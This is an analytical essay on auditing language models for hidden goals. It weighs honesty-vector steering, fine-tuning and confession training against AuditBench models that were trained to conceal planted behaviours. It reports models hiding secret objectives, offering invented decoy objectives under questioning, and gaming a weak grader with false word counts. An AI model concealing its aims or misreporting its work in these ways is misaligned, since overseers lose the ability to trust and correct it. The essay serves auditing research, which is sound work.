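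For questions about history, it matters little whether steering stops the model from censoring itself or changes the role it plays. If the model has learned a mostly accurate account from its training text, either change will tend to bring that account out, since an "Unbiased AI" would also report what the text contains. But the training text is unlikely to describe the model's own hidden aims, so a model playing a new role might invent an answer about them.

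Casademunt and colleagues also trained a probe to identify untruthful replies, using the same 306 pairs used to build the factual vector. Its balanced accuracy was 83% on the smaller model and 71% on the larger one, even though steering helped the larger model more.

### What carries over to questions about goals

The censorship results are the most relevant to an audit. No system prompt tells the Qwen models to lie, and the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, so the gains on the larger model can't come from weakening an instruction in the prompt. Such weakening may explain part of Herbster and colleagues' success with their own scenarios. Steering can reveal at least some knowledge that training has taught a model to withhold. If a model holds a belief about its goal in much the same way as it holds facts about Charter 08, it is reasonable to hope that steering will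 reveal that belief too. Models that learned about their planted behaviour from documents come closest to this case.

A model's denial under steering is weak evidence that it has no hidden goal. Even the larger Qwen model still included a falsehood in about a quarter of its steered replies. Pooling ten replies may not help, because it works only if the model tells the truth more often than it lies, so a model that hides its goal every time would go undetected.

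Another problem with steered admissions is that researchers used the known answers both to choose the intervention and to grade it. They needed those answers to reject the admission vector and to notice that steering a narrow band of layers made Llama less honest. An auditor asking about an unknown goal would have to choose the vector, layer and strength using factual lies, then trust those choices on a different kind of question. There is some reason to doubt that they would carry over, since Hopkins and colleagues found that lie detectors fine-tuned on one collection of lies barely beat simple prompting on others.

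To answer questions about its goals, a model must also report on itself, which may be harder than reporting a fact. Casademunt and colleagues had the unsteered Qwen models judge the accuracy of their own replies. They presented the reply as another model's work and, separately, asked the model whether its last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table shows how often each model called a reply inaccurate.

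| Model and question | Untruthful replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as another model's work | 80.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, as its own | 77.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as another model's work | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as its own | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The smaller model could recognise nearly all of the falsehoods, but it admitted to only a fifth of them when asked about its own replies. It also said that half of its truthful replies were inaccurate. Honesty fine-tuning raised its correct admissions to 76.1% and left the false ones at 50.0%. In the larger model, the same training did not increase correct admissions but doubled the false ones to 55.1%. The researchers did not repeat this test with steering, but the fine-tuning results show that a method can make a model more accurate about the world while also making it more likely to admit to falsehoods it has not told.

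## Interviewing models with a planted hidden behaviour

To check whether a steered model is telling the truth about itself, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They can plant a behaviour, train the model to deny it, and interview the model with and without steering. Two studies have done this with honesty vectors on models from AuditBench, and their results conflict.

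### How the models learn a behaviour and its denial

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model to conceal it in two ways, which gives four versions per behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

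Half of the models learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations. The researchers had a version of Claude play PRISM-4, the fictitious assistant, with that behaviour, then trained Llama on 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents per behaviour, which describe tests that revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4. The researchers based the documents on a background story in which PRISM-4 denies the behaviour, so these models may have learned about the denial too.

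For the concealment training that followed, an automated interrogator tried to get confessions out of Claude, which was playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote each confession as an innocent reply. The milder version of the training taught Llama to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stricter version also taught it to avoid the original confessions. In a shorter account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter version cut confessions from about 51% to 2% of test prompts for document-trained models, and from about 9% to 1% for conversation-trained ones.

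### The investigator with a steering tool

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour is. After writing 25,000 tokens of questions and notes, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess correctly describes the planted behaviour. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

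When the investigator has the honesty tool, it gets an ordinary reply and a steered reply of up to 100 tokens to each question. The vector comes from the parenting adviser's admission and denial. The researchers recompute it in each model and add it at layer 40.

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation with honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Many varied prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |

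Honesty steering therefore reduced the number of successes from about 318 to about 200. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that steered models often admit to misalignment they do not have. The investigator then notices that the two replies differ and spends its time on a false lead. In their shorter account, the researchers say that this happens "sometimes", and they give no count in either version. Some of these admissions may be true, because the researchers did not remove the quirks Llama had before they trained it. For example, a model with a planted preference for Russia could be right to say that it flatters people.

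How the researchers tuned the vector may have contributed to the problem. They asked 12 of the models 20 questions at each steering strength, without an investigator, and a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each reply was strong evidence of it. This test counts true admissions but doesn't penalise false ones. In a related test, a tool passes on a model if at least 10% of its outputs are strong evidence, so one true admission and nine invented ones would be enough. The judge can identify the true admission because it knows the planted behaviour, but the investigator has to work out which of the ten to believe.

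The researchers ran the same kind of test with vectors they built for a pirate, a cartoonish villain, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid character, which provides a rough control. All four drew out less evidence than the honesty vector. A villain might be expected to boast of secret aims, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that any change of role will bring out the planted behaviour.

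Steering a model towards confession sometimes helps the investigation. A second vector contrasts replies that open like a confession with replies that open "I'd be happy to help with that." Steering with this vector worked better than plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours in document-trained models with the milder concealment training.

### A vector built from disclosed failures

Herbster and colleagues built their vector from 50 scenarios in which the model is responsible for a failure and an honest reply would disclose it. For each scenario, the model itself writes two replies, one under a system prompt that asks for honesty and one under a prompt that asks for concealment.

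The researchers average the activations over each reply to get a single point, e. They then fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is honest:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

The classifier learns a list of weights w and a number b. Dividing w by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The position of an activation h along that direction is ρ = h·u, and the classifier gives even odds when ρ is at the boundary m = −b/‖w‖.

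The team compared three rules for steering with this direction. The fixed rule is the addition described earlier, which moves every token by the same amount. The other two change a token only if it falls on the dishonest side of the boundary (ρ < m).

- The target rule moves the token to a set position s: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u, where s = μ + ασ. Here μ is the average position of the honest replies and σ is their standard deviation.
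- The mirror rule moves the token across the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u. With α = 1, the token ends up as far beyond the boundary as it started short of it.

To see the difference, suppose that dishonest replies average −1, honest replies average +3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at +1. The table uses the strengths that worked best on Llama, which were 4 for the fixed and mirror rules and 36 for the target rule.

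| Token's position before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (typical dishonest reply) | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.9 (just short of the boundary) | 16.9 | 21 | 1.7 |
| 2 (honest side) | 18 | 2 | 2 |

All three rules push a typical dishonest token far beyond the honest average. They differ in how they treat tokens that needed little or no correction. The next table shows results on Llama. The disclosure score, on the 0 to 100 scale, is for replies given under an instruction to conceal. Replies given under an instruction to be honest score 93. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is included to show how much steering reduces general ability.

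| Rule | Disclosure score | MASK honesty | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

On Llama, the two rules that lead to the most disclosure also do the most damage. The target rule does so much damage because neutral text, such as an ordinary exam question, often falls near or below the boundary. The rule treats this text as dishonest and moves it all the way to the target. On Qwen3.6-27B, both selective rules lowered MMLU scores by less than three points, and all three rules raised MASK honesty from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%.

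The position of neutral text also matters in an audit. Selective steering leaves an honest denial alone only if the denial falls on the honest side of the boundary. If a clean Llama's plain "no" falls near the boundary with other neutral text, the target rule could push it as hard as it pushes a lie, while the mirror rule would barely move it.

### A game of liars and a model trained on bad advice

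The team also tested the vector on lies that no prompt had spelled out. In the game Among Us, two impostors must deceive the other players, the crewmates, to win. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule.

Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, arguing that these two rules do not measurably reduce ability. But in their own exam results, the target rule did measurably reduce Llama's ability, so some of the 95% may come from impostors who simply played worse. The 80% is better evidence of honesty. Because the researchers know every player's role, they could also have tested for false confessions by steering the innocent crewmates and counting how many confessed to being impostors, but they left the crewmates unsteered.

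In another experiment, fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, up from none, and lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. A vector taken from the original Llama raised the fine-tuned model's honesty to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule. This suggests that auditors can build a vector on a model they trust and use it on a later version they don't trust.

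Steering also reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. This is useful for safety, but it makes interviews harder to interpret. If steering changes how the model behaves as well as what it discloses, a steered model's statement that it means no harm might be true of the steered model but false of the unsteered model that people will use.

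### Why the two AuditBench results differ

Herbster and colleagues gave their vector to an AuditBench investigator, using the target and mirror rules. They tested only the document-trained models, which make up half the suite. The table shows the share of runs in which the investigator found the planted behaviour.

| Tool | Success on document-trained models |
|---|---|
| Original honesty vector | 35% to 39% |
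| No steering | 42% to 44% |
| Herbster and colleagues' vector | 83% to 91% |
| Varied prompts for raw text completion (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 83% to 87% |

The choice of models cannot explain the gap between the two vectors, because the figures for the original vector come from the same kinds of model. But it does limit how far the new result applies. The original vector lowered the investigator's score by only about 6 percentage points on these models, against 13 over the whole suite. If the figures from the two studies are comparable, it must have lowered the score by about 20 points on the conversation-trained models. This estimate is rough, partly because Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the data for the stricter concealment training and retrained the affected models. But it fits the expectation that steering works better on models that have learned a description of their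 behaviour, and it suggests that Herbster and colleagues left out the harder cases.

Selective steering is probably not the main reason either. On MASK, the fixed rule scored between the two selective ones, so the vector can make Llama more honest without a selective rule. The investigator also doesn't seem to rely on the model keeping its general ability, since the target rule did well on AuditBench even though it lowered the model's exam score. The team did not report results for the fixed rule on AuditBench, which would have settled the question.

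The layer is a better candidate. Herbster and colleagues chose layer 26 after a full search, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues varied the strength of their vector but report results only for layer 40.

The vectors also come from very different examples, one from a single scripted pair and the other from 50 scenarios in the model's own words. The choice of formula matters less, because on Llama the classifier's direction is nearly the same as a plain difference of averages (cosine similarity 0.94, where 1 means identical).

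Herbster and colleagues credit their AuditBench gain to the selective rules and the new examples. They point to the examples and the layer to explain why earlier studies found steering weak. The MASK scores make the examples and the layer the likelier explanation on AuditBench too. But the two tools differ in their rules, examples and layer, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Running both vectors at both layers under each rule would separate their effects.

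The newer scenarios are better examples, but the honest reply admits a fault in all 50 of them, as it does in the parenting conversation. The newer vector may therefore still push models towards admitting things, even if it is much better at bringing out the right admissions.

### Hits without false alarms

The AuditBench score makes this hard to check. Suppose one steered model admits only to its planted behaviour, and another also admits to nine invented ones. An investigator that lists every admission succeeds with both models. False admissions reduce the score only indirectly, by using up the investigator's time or filling the ten guesses so that the true behaviour is left out.

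The 83% to 91% result is still strong evidence that the steered models revealed specific, true information about the behaviours planted in them, despite further training to withhold it. The investigator does not have the list of 14 behaviours, and a vague guess does not count, so a vector that only made models confess to vague or random faults could not produce this result.

It is less clear that the models revealed the planted behaviour by becoming honest. Raw text completion does about as well on the same models, and there the model continues fragments of text instead of answering as an assistant. Models trained on documents tend to reproduce what they have read when used this way. Steering might similarly weaken the effect of the model's training as a discreet assistant, so that it reproduces the documents. Giving the investigator a random vector of equal size to steer with would help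 test this, but neither study reports doing so.

In their discussion, Herbster and colleagues use "confession rate" for the rate at which the investigator guessed correctly. But an investigator can guess correctly because the model displayed the habit, even if it never admitted to it.

Neither study reports steering a clean model and counting how often it falsely confesses. Sheshadri and colleagues use the clean Llama to measure how often each behaviour appears by chance. Herbster and colleagues steer it on exams, on MASK and in Among Us. Cooney, Africa and Irving found that this model, without steering, falsely confessed to AuditBench behaviours in nearly a fifth of the cases they tried. Steering might raise or lower that rate.

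Other audits have included clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. AuditBench could provide a similar check without a clean model if researchers asked every steered model about all 14 behaviours, because each model lacks 13 of them. If the models admitted to the planted behaviour 90% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, asking a model once about each behaviour would produce an average of 1.3 false admissions and 0.9 true ones.

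### Whose behaviour the model admits to

All of these interviews begin with a system prompt identifying the model as PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company called Nexus Research. A completely candid Llama might therefore say that it is Llama and has been told to play another model. The concealment training discouraged that answer, because the rewriting removed both the confessions and any suggestion that PRISM-4 was fictional or a role.

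A steered admission from one of these models is therefore best understood as a statement about PRISM-4. It does have some basis in the models' behaviour, since they act as the documents describe when given the PRISM-4 prompt. But a model that picks up a goal in ordinary training will not usually have been trained on 40,000 documents about that goal. In that respect it is more like the conversation-trained models, for which there are no reported results with the newer vector.

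Most of the 14 behaviours are also more like habits than goals, such as inventing citations, becoming increasingly peppy, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Only a few descriptions mention something the model wants or cares about, such as the user's emotional attachment or the welfare of animals. A model could learn to say "I flatter people" without being able to say what it is trying to achieve.

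### Training a model to report its objective

*Spilling the Beans* changes the model's weights instead of using a steering vector. It fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model answers correctly and says yes when asked whether its answer was true. In the other half, it answers wrongly and admits this when asked. These examples have the balance that both steering vectors lack, because the honest reply is an admission only when the model's answer was wrong.

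They then gave the model long tasks, with a system prompt that contained a secret objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. One such objective was to book only American Airlines flights, even when these cost far more. In control runs, the model had the ordinary task without a secret objective.

When asked directly, the fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it admitted every secret objective and never claimed one it lacked. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a secret objective. The rate of false admissions in the control runs was 0% to 1%. The fine-tuned model also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task.

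The researchers also tested whether the training depended on the model's beliefs by repeating it with hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently gets wrong. Most of the effect on secret objectives disappeared when the "admissions" matched the correct answers rather than the model's beliefs, and much of it returned when they matched its mistaken beliefs. This is better evidence that a method works through belief than either steering study offers.

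Another experiment showed that a model can begin a confession and still hide part of the truth. The researchers began Claude Sonnet 4's reply for it, with words such as "My secret objective is", and it revealed every detail. They then gave it an innocent decoy objective to offer if questioned. Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of the interrogations, sometimes with invented details, and on three of the four tasks it revealed 40% to 48% less about its real objective. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks. Neither steering study gave its models a decoy, so it is unknown whether a steered model would confess to the real behaviour or offer the decoy instead.

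The fine-tuned model had an easier task than the AuditBench models because its objective was written in the prompt. Some of its candour may also come from being less obedient. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. The researchers doubt that this is the main cause of its candour. They did not test objectives that a model acquires in training, and they warn that a model might learn to pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

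## Whether steering raises agreement with the interviewer

A confession from a steered model is good evidence only if a model with nothing to confess would have answered differently. The fourth premise of the argument for steering is therefore that the vector does not increase true and false admissions alike. Sheshadri and colleagues' report of false admissions casts doubt on that premise. These admissions may occur because the vector makes a model agree with whatever its interviewer suggests.

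### What counts as agreement

An auditor might say, "We suspect that you try to make users emotionally attached to you. Are we right?" The auditor has already named the aim, so the model only has to say yes. A model agrees with a framing when it accepts a claim because the question suggests it, whatever the model believes.

A steered model might say "yes" for reasons other than agreement with the interviewer. It might be disclosing a belief it had withheld, or flattering the user by saying what they would like to hear. Flattery can conflict with agreement. If a user says "I'm afraid this poem is terrible", a model that agrees will criticize the poem, while one that flatters will praise it. Tests of sycophancy often measure agreement with a user's stated opinion, so they can pick up both. The model might also have a general tendency to say "yes", regardless of what that answer means.

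Auditors can separate some explanations for a steered model's admission by changing the wording of the question. After accusing the model of having a particular aim, they could ask "Are we mistaken?", which makes "no" the admission instead of "yes". A model that goes along with the suspicion would then say no, while one that merely favours the word "yes" would deny the aim. A model that is disclosing would admit the aim under either wording, but only if it believes it has the aim.

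### How more admissions can be weaker evidence

An earlier example showed that steering can produce more admissions while making each one weaker evidence of a hidden goal. How much weaker depends on how common hidden goals are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a hidden goal. When an auditor asks without steering, 10% of the models with a hidden goal admit to one, and so do 2% of the clean models. With steering, 60% of the models with a hidden goal admit to one, and so do 40% of the clean models.

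Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an admission is from a model with a hidden goal than from a clean one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model which admits a hidden goal really has one:

P(goal | admission) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of models with a hidden goal (0.1), a is their admission rate, and b is the admission rate of clean models.

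| | Hidden-goal models that admit | Clean models that admit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden goal after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 10% | 2% | 5 | 36% |
| With steering | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |

Out of 1,000 models, plain questions produce 28 admissions, 10 of them true, while steering produces 420, 60 of them true. Steering finds six times as many of the models with a hidden goal, but each admission is much less likely to be true (about 14%, compared with 36%). An auditor who can easily check 420 models might still prefer steering, but one who has only a single model and its answer should not.

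A switch from no to yes under steering is slightly weaker evidence still. If every model that says yes without steering also says yes with it, 50% of the models with a hidden goal and 38% of the clean ones switch. A model that switches then has about a 13% chance of having a hidden goal, barely above the auditor's starting estimate of 10%.

If 60% of models that have a goal admit it when steered, a steered admission would be better evidence than an unsteered one only if fewer than 12% of models without the goal also claimed to have it when steered. Nobody has published this false admission rate for an honesty vector.

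These calculations treat every admission as a yes without details. A confession is much stronger evidence when it includes specific, correct details, like those behind Herbster and colleagues' success on AuditBench, provided the question didn't supply them.

### Models that follow the question without steering

Even without steering, some models' answers depend on how the question is worded. *Did you lie?* compares the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Eleven of the published questions ask about some form of that objective, so the trained model should say yes to all of them and the ordinary one should say no. The trained model said yes to three and the ordinary model to four, so a yes to these questions was not evidence of the objective. The trained model also said it had a secret objective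 to take over the world, which nobody had given it, but said no when asked only whether it had a secret objective.

The problem varies widely between models. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. One Google model and two OpenAI models made no false confessions.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an example of where false details come from. The researchers trained student models on the output of teacher models, most of which had a planted quirk. One teacher was benign, so its student had no quirk to reveal. When questioned, that student still confessed to something specific and sinister. Its stated goals shared a theme of maximising engagement and collecting data, but the rest depended largely on the question. If an investigator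 had suggested emotional attachment, the student might well have given a convincing account of it.

Agreement can also be hard to tell from a leaning towards one conclusion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the same items to a model in several wordings. In one task, the model judged 1,246 passages, half of which contained a contract clause that caps liability. It agreed that the clause was there in 272 cases, and when the statement said the clause was not there, it agreed in 926. The model was leaning towards "no such clause" both times, but a researcher who used only one wording would have called it contrary in the first case or agreeable in the second.

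### What steering does to unrelated questions

The best data on whether steering makes a model say "yes" come from experiments on introspection. Researchers add a vector for some concept, such as oceans, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. A yes is evidence of detection only if the vector doesn't also make the model say yes to unrelated questions, so the researchers ask those too. None of these experiments used an honesty vector, but they show how adding a vector can affect an answer, whatever the vector is meant to represent.

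Two steering studies found almost no general tendency to say yes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injecting concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 did not raise the number of yes answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked two very large open models, a Llama and a Qwen, 20 questions such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, with 750 steered trials per question. The steered Llama said yes less than 1% of the time on 18 of the questions, and the steered Qwen did so on 14.

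*Introspection or confusion?* reports the opposite result. Steered models of up to 22 billion parameters sometimes said yes when asked whether they believe that 1+1=3. This tendency varied with the layer and steering strength in the same pattern as their answers about injected thoughts. Random vectors had a similar effect on the question about injected thoughts.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the same sum on Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that there is no bias towards yes. I think its numbers suggest that there is one.

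The researchers' score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so zero means the two answers are equally likely. The average score for "1+1=3" was about zero, although a model that knows the sum should score far below zero. The scores for the sum and for the injected thought had a correlation of 0.999, so whatever changed one score also changed the other.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the effect. Let d be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If these are the only two answers, the chance of a yes is:

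P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose steering adds 2 to d. If a model firmly rejects a claim, d might go from −8 to −6, which raises its chance of saying yes from 0.03% to 0.25%, too small a change to notice by counting answers. If the model is unsure, d might go from −1 to +1, which raises its chance of saying yes from 27% to 73%. A control question about penguins can therefore look unaffected while the same steering reverses the answer to a question the model is unsure about.

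*Introspection or entropy?* measures d directly in 14 open models. On average, injecting a concept moved answers no further towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts than on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", although individual models differed widely in both directions. The post also tests reversed questions, such as whether the Earth is round. If steering simply favoured "yes", it should strengthen the "yes" answer to these, but several models moved towards "no". The results for whole models were noisy. The pattern was clearer across individual questions, where strong preferences for either answer shrank towards zero. On this account, steering weakens the model's existing preference, whether for "yes" or "no".

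Lederman and Mahowald's results partly fit this. Without steering, their Qwen model said yes to two of the 20 questions, and with steering it said yes to them only 54% and 52% of the time. They asked each question only once without steering, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the shrinking is evidently not universal. On questions that the models had answered with no, they measured the odds of "yes" layer by layer inside the models and found that steering mostly left those odds unchanged or lowered them.

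An auditor should worry that steering may raise agreement with the interviewer, because most models deny having hidden aims. If steering weakens that denial, both models with a hidden aim and clean models will admit to one more often. The invented rates of 60% and 40% are both close to 50%, and a vector that only made models unsure could produce similar rates.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests that the risk is greater for questions the model often gets wrong than for questions with obvious answers. Injecting a concept changed the chance of a yes by up to 25.8 percentage points on the hard questions, but by less than 0.2 points on the obvious ones. The change was as large as 39.1 points on questions about the injection itself. Questions about a model's own aims probably belong with the hard ones. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect in this experiment but did have an effect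 in *Introspection or confusion?*, so auditors can't assume that a random vector will be harmless in the model they are studying.

### When the interview supplies the story

Lederman and Mahowald also tested something closer to agreement with a framing. They kept the script of the introspection experiment, in which a researcher claims to be able to change the model's internal state on half of the trials, but replaced the injected thought with something absurd. At one strong setting, the steered Qwen said in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It never made the claim about Trump without steering.

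The same model said yes in only 0.4% of steered trials when asked outright whether it has a physical form. The comparison is rough because the 0.4% averages over many layers and steering strengths, but the gap is large. The script and the vector together get the model to accept a claim it would otherwise reject, and neither seems to be enough by itself.

In another test, the model read a transcript about a different model and had to say whether that model had received an injected thought, which it had no way of knowing. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detect something, because at other layers the models said yes about themselves much more often than in any of these controls.

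In an audit, the auditor tells the model that it may have a hidden aim, asks about it and follows up on anything that sounds suspicious. If an honesty vector acts like these concept vectors, it could make a model with no hidden aim agree that it has one without changing its answers about penguins, so factual control questions would not expose the problem.

The models also had to say what the injected thought was about. When Qwen got this wrong, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. It seems to have noticed something unusual and filled in the rest with a stock answer. A steered model that accepts that it has a hidden aim could fill in the aim the same way, and the stock answers for an AI are engagement and data collection. *Introspection or entropy?* found a similar lack of detail. Its models were no more likely to report a thought about oceans after researchers injected oceans than after they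 injected something as remote as masquerades.

### Honesty vectors that reduce agreement

There is also evidence that honesty steering makes models less agreeable. The oldest comes from the 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, in which subtracting a sycophancy vector improved a model's TruthfulQA answers. The vector came from 5,000 pairs of replies that either matched or contradicted the opinion of the person asking. The model said that fortune cookies come from China, "of course", when the vector was added, but that their origin is a bit of a mystery when it was subtracted. If untruthfulness and agreement share a direction, steering towards truth should make a model less willing to agree with an auditor.

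Many TruthfulQA questions have one popular answer and one true one, and a reader of the post pointed out that almost any disturbance might shift the model from the popular answer to the true one. The reader suggested trying unrelated vectors, such as one for love against hate, but the post includes no such control. Its author added that the sycophancy vector changed what the model said about its priorities. When asked whether it is better to sound good or to be correct, the steered model was more likely to prefer sounding nice. That answer may have been accurate for the steered model, which does put sounding nice first, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know about the model without the vector.

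In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reduced two models' agreement with users by steering with existing vectors for three critical roles (a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate). They used examples of sycophancy only to tune the steering strength. They measured agreement by how strongly the models preferred the answer that matched a user's philosophical opinion. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the reduction that a purpose-built sycophancy vector achieved on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% on Qwen3 32B. The sceptic and judge vectors didn't make Qwen disagree with facts in a small test, where it still answered correctly on all 16 true and false claims.

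The result for Qwen is weaker than it looks, because ten random vectors of the same size also reduced agreement on average, and the role vectors reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. On Gemma, random vectors had very little effect.

An honesty vector built from fact checkers and whistleblowers may well contain some of the same scepticism. It is less clear how this would affect an audit, because a sceptical character might doubt either the auditor's suspicions or the developer's assurance that the model has no hidden aims. A test of agreement with users' opinions can't show which.

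Kelkar and colleagues also found that the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, even though both kinds reduced agreement. Showing that an honesty vector points in a different direction from a sycophancy vector therefore doesn't rule out an effect on agreement, so auditors have to check the model's answers.

The most direct evidence comes from Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*. They instructed a small Gemma model to manipulate the user, for example by implying expertise it lacked or inventing a shortage. They then trained a vector on a single example to make the model give its ordinary honest reply despite the instructions. For the kinds of manipulation they kept after checking their data, human readers judged the unsteered reply more manipulative than the steered one 89% of the time. Steering also raised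 the average correctness score from 2.6 to 3.7 out of 5, about the same as for replies written without the instructions.

The team wanted the steered replies to help another language model judge the original replies by comparison. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judge scored 0.846 when it saw only the original reply. It scored 0.876 when it also saw a reply from a model that had been asked to be honest, and 0.911 when it also saw a steered reply. Adding a second random reply instead lowered the score to 0.778, so having another reply to compare was not enough to improve the judging.

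They also used a separate vector to steer feedback on poems that the user claimed to like. The steered alternatives helped the weakest judge a good deal but made the strongest one slightly worse. The weakest judge's improvement suggests that the steered feedback was less flattering, though the researchers measured this only through the judges.

These results are evidence against the idea that the vector simply makes the model more agreeable, since a more agreeable model would have been more willing to follow the manipulative instructions and to praise the poem. They don't rule out that the vector makes the model more likely to agree with an accusation, because no user in the study accused the model of anything. Eshuijs and colleagues say that their vector may partly capture hedging and disclaimers, and it also made the model mention more often that it is an AI. The vector from the parenting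 adviser's admission and denial probably has the opposite effect, so a finding about one vector may not hold for the other.

### The dispute over confession training

OpenAI has had the same problem with a method that changes the model's weights. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a report on whether it did what it should have done. The reward for the confession depends only on whether the confession is honest, and the model keeps the reward for its original answer even if it confesses to cheating.

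They then sorted the confessions by whether the model had misbehaved. When it had, training made it much more likely to say so plainly and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed little in the other cases, because the model already claimed good behaviour or did not mention the subject.

In an exchange with the researchers, Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, doubted that the gain came from honesty. An analysis of the model's mistaken confessions before training had found no deliberate omissions, so there may have been no lies to correct. Training might instead have made the confessions more thorough, or made the model more inclined to say yes. Wu acknowledged that training had slightly raised false confessions on some tests, as one would expect if longer confessions mention more faults. But testing used a different judge from training, which makes it less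 likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. Wu thought honesty might have improved too.

The researchers' best evidence comes from a writing task that set the number of words per sentence. The model learned to fool a weak grader by printing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. Its confessions about this became almost 100% accurate, even though the same weak model graded them. Barak and colleagues add that accuracy was also high when the model had followed the rules, which a growing tendency to say yes would not explain. Marks thought the confessions might have improved even without training to confess. The researchers did not expect this, but it remains possible because they had not run that comparison.

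A model that admits to a wrong word count can check by recounting the words in the sentence, but it has no similar record of its goals. If steering changed its answer about them from "I am not sure" to "yes", nothing would ensure that the new answer was true.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing studies leave five explanations open for the rise in admissions under steering. The model may be disclosing goals it has, agreeing with the interviewer's framing, saying yes more often to any question, shifting towards an even split between yes and no, or playing a frank character and inventing what that character would confess. A single experiment could test all five.

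Researchers would need models that are known to conceal a planted aim, and models without one that have the same system prompt. They would ask every model about its real aim, if it has one, and about made-up aims that no model in the experiment has. Some made-up aims should fit common stories about AI, such as gathering power, and others should be dull, such as promoting a brand of tea. Researchers would ask each question in a new conversation so that one suggestion could not affect the next answer.

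The table shows the predicted effect of the honesty vector on admissions. Where an entry has two parts, the first is for an aim the model has and the second is for an aim it lacks. Only the second applies to a clean model.

| Question | Disclosure | Agreement with the framing | General yes | Pull towards even odds | Candid role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We suspect that you do X. Are we right?" | Rise / no change | Rise / rise | Rise / rise | Rise / rise | Rise if X suits the part |
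| "We suspect that you do X. Are we mistaken?" | Rise / no change | Rise / rise | No rise / no rise | Rise / rise | Rise if X suits the part |
| "We are sure that you do not do X. Are we right?" | Rise / no change | No rise / no rise | No rise / no rise | Rise / rise | Rise if X suits the part |
| "What are you trying to achieve?" | Names the real aim / names no hidden aim | No change / no change | No change / no change | Vaguer or more varied answers | Names an aim that suits the part, real or not |

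An auditor would most naturally ask the first question, but researchers can use it to distinguish disclosure from the other explanations only if they include sham aims. If they include only real aims, all the explanations can predict a rise in agreement.

To test for flattery, the interviewer could voice a suspicion and add that they would be relieved to be wrong. Steering should then produce fewer admissions if it makes the model flatter the interviewer, and more if it makes the model agree with the suspicion.

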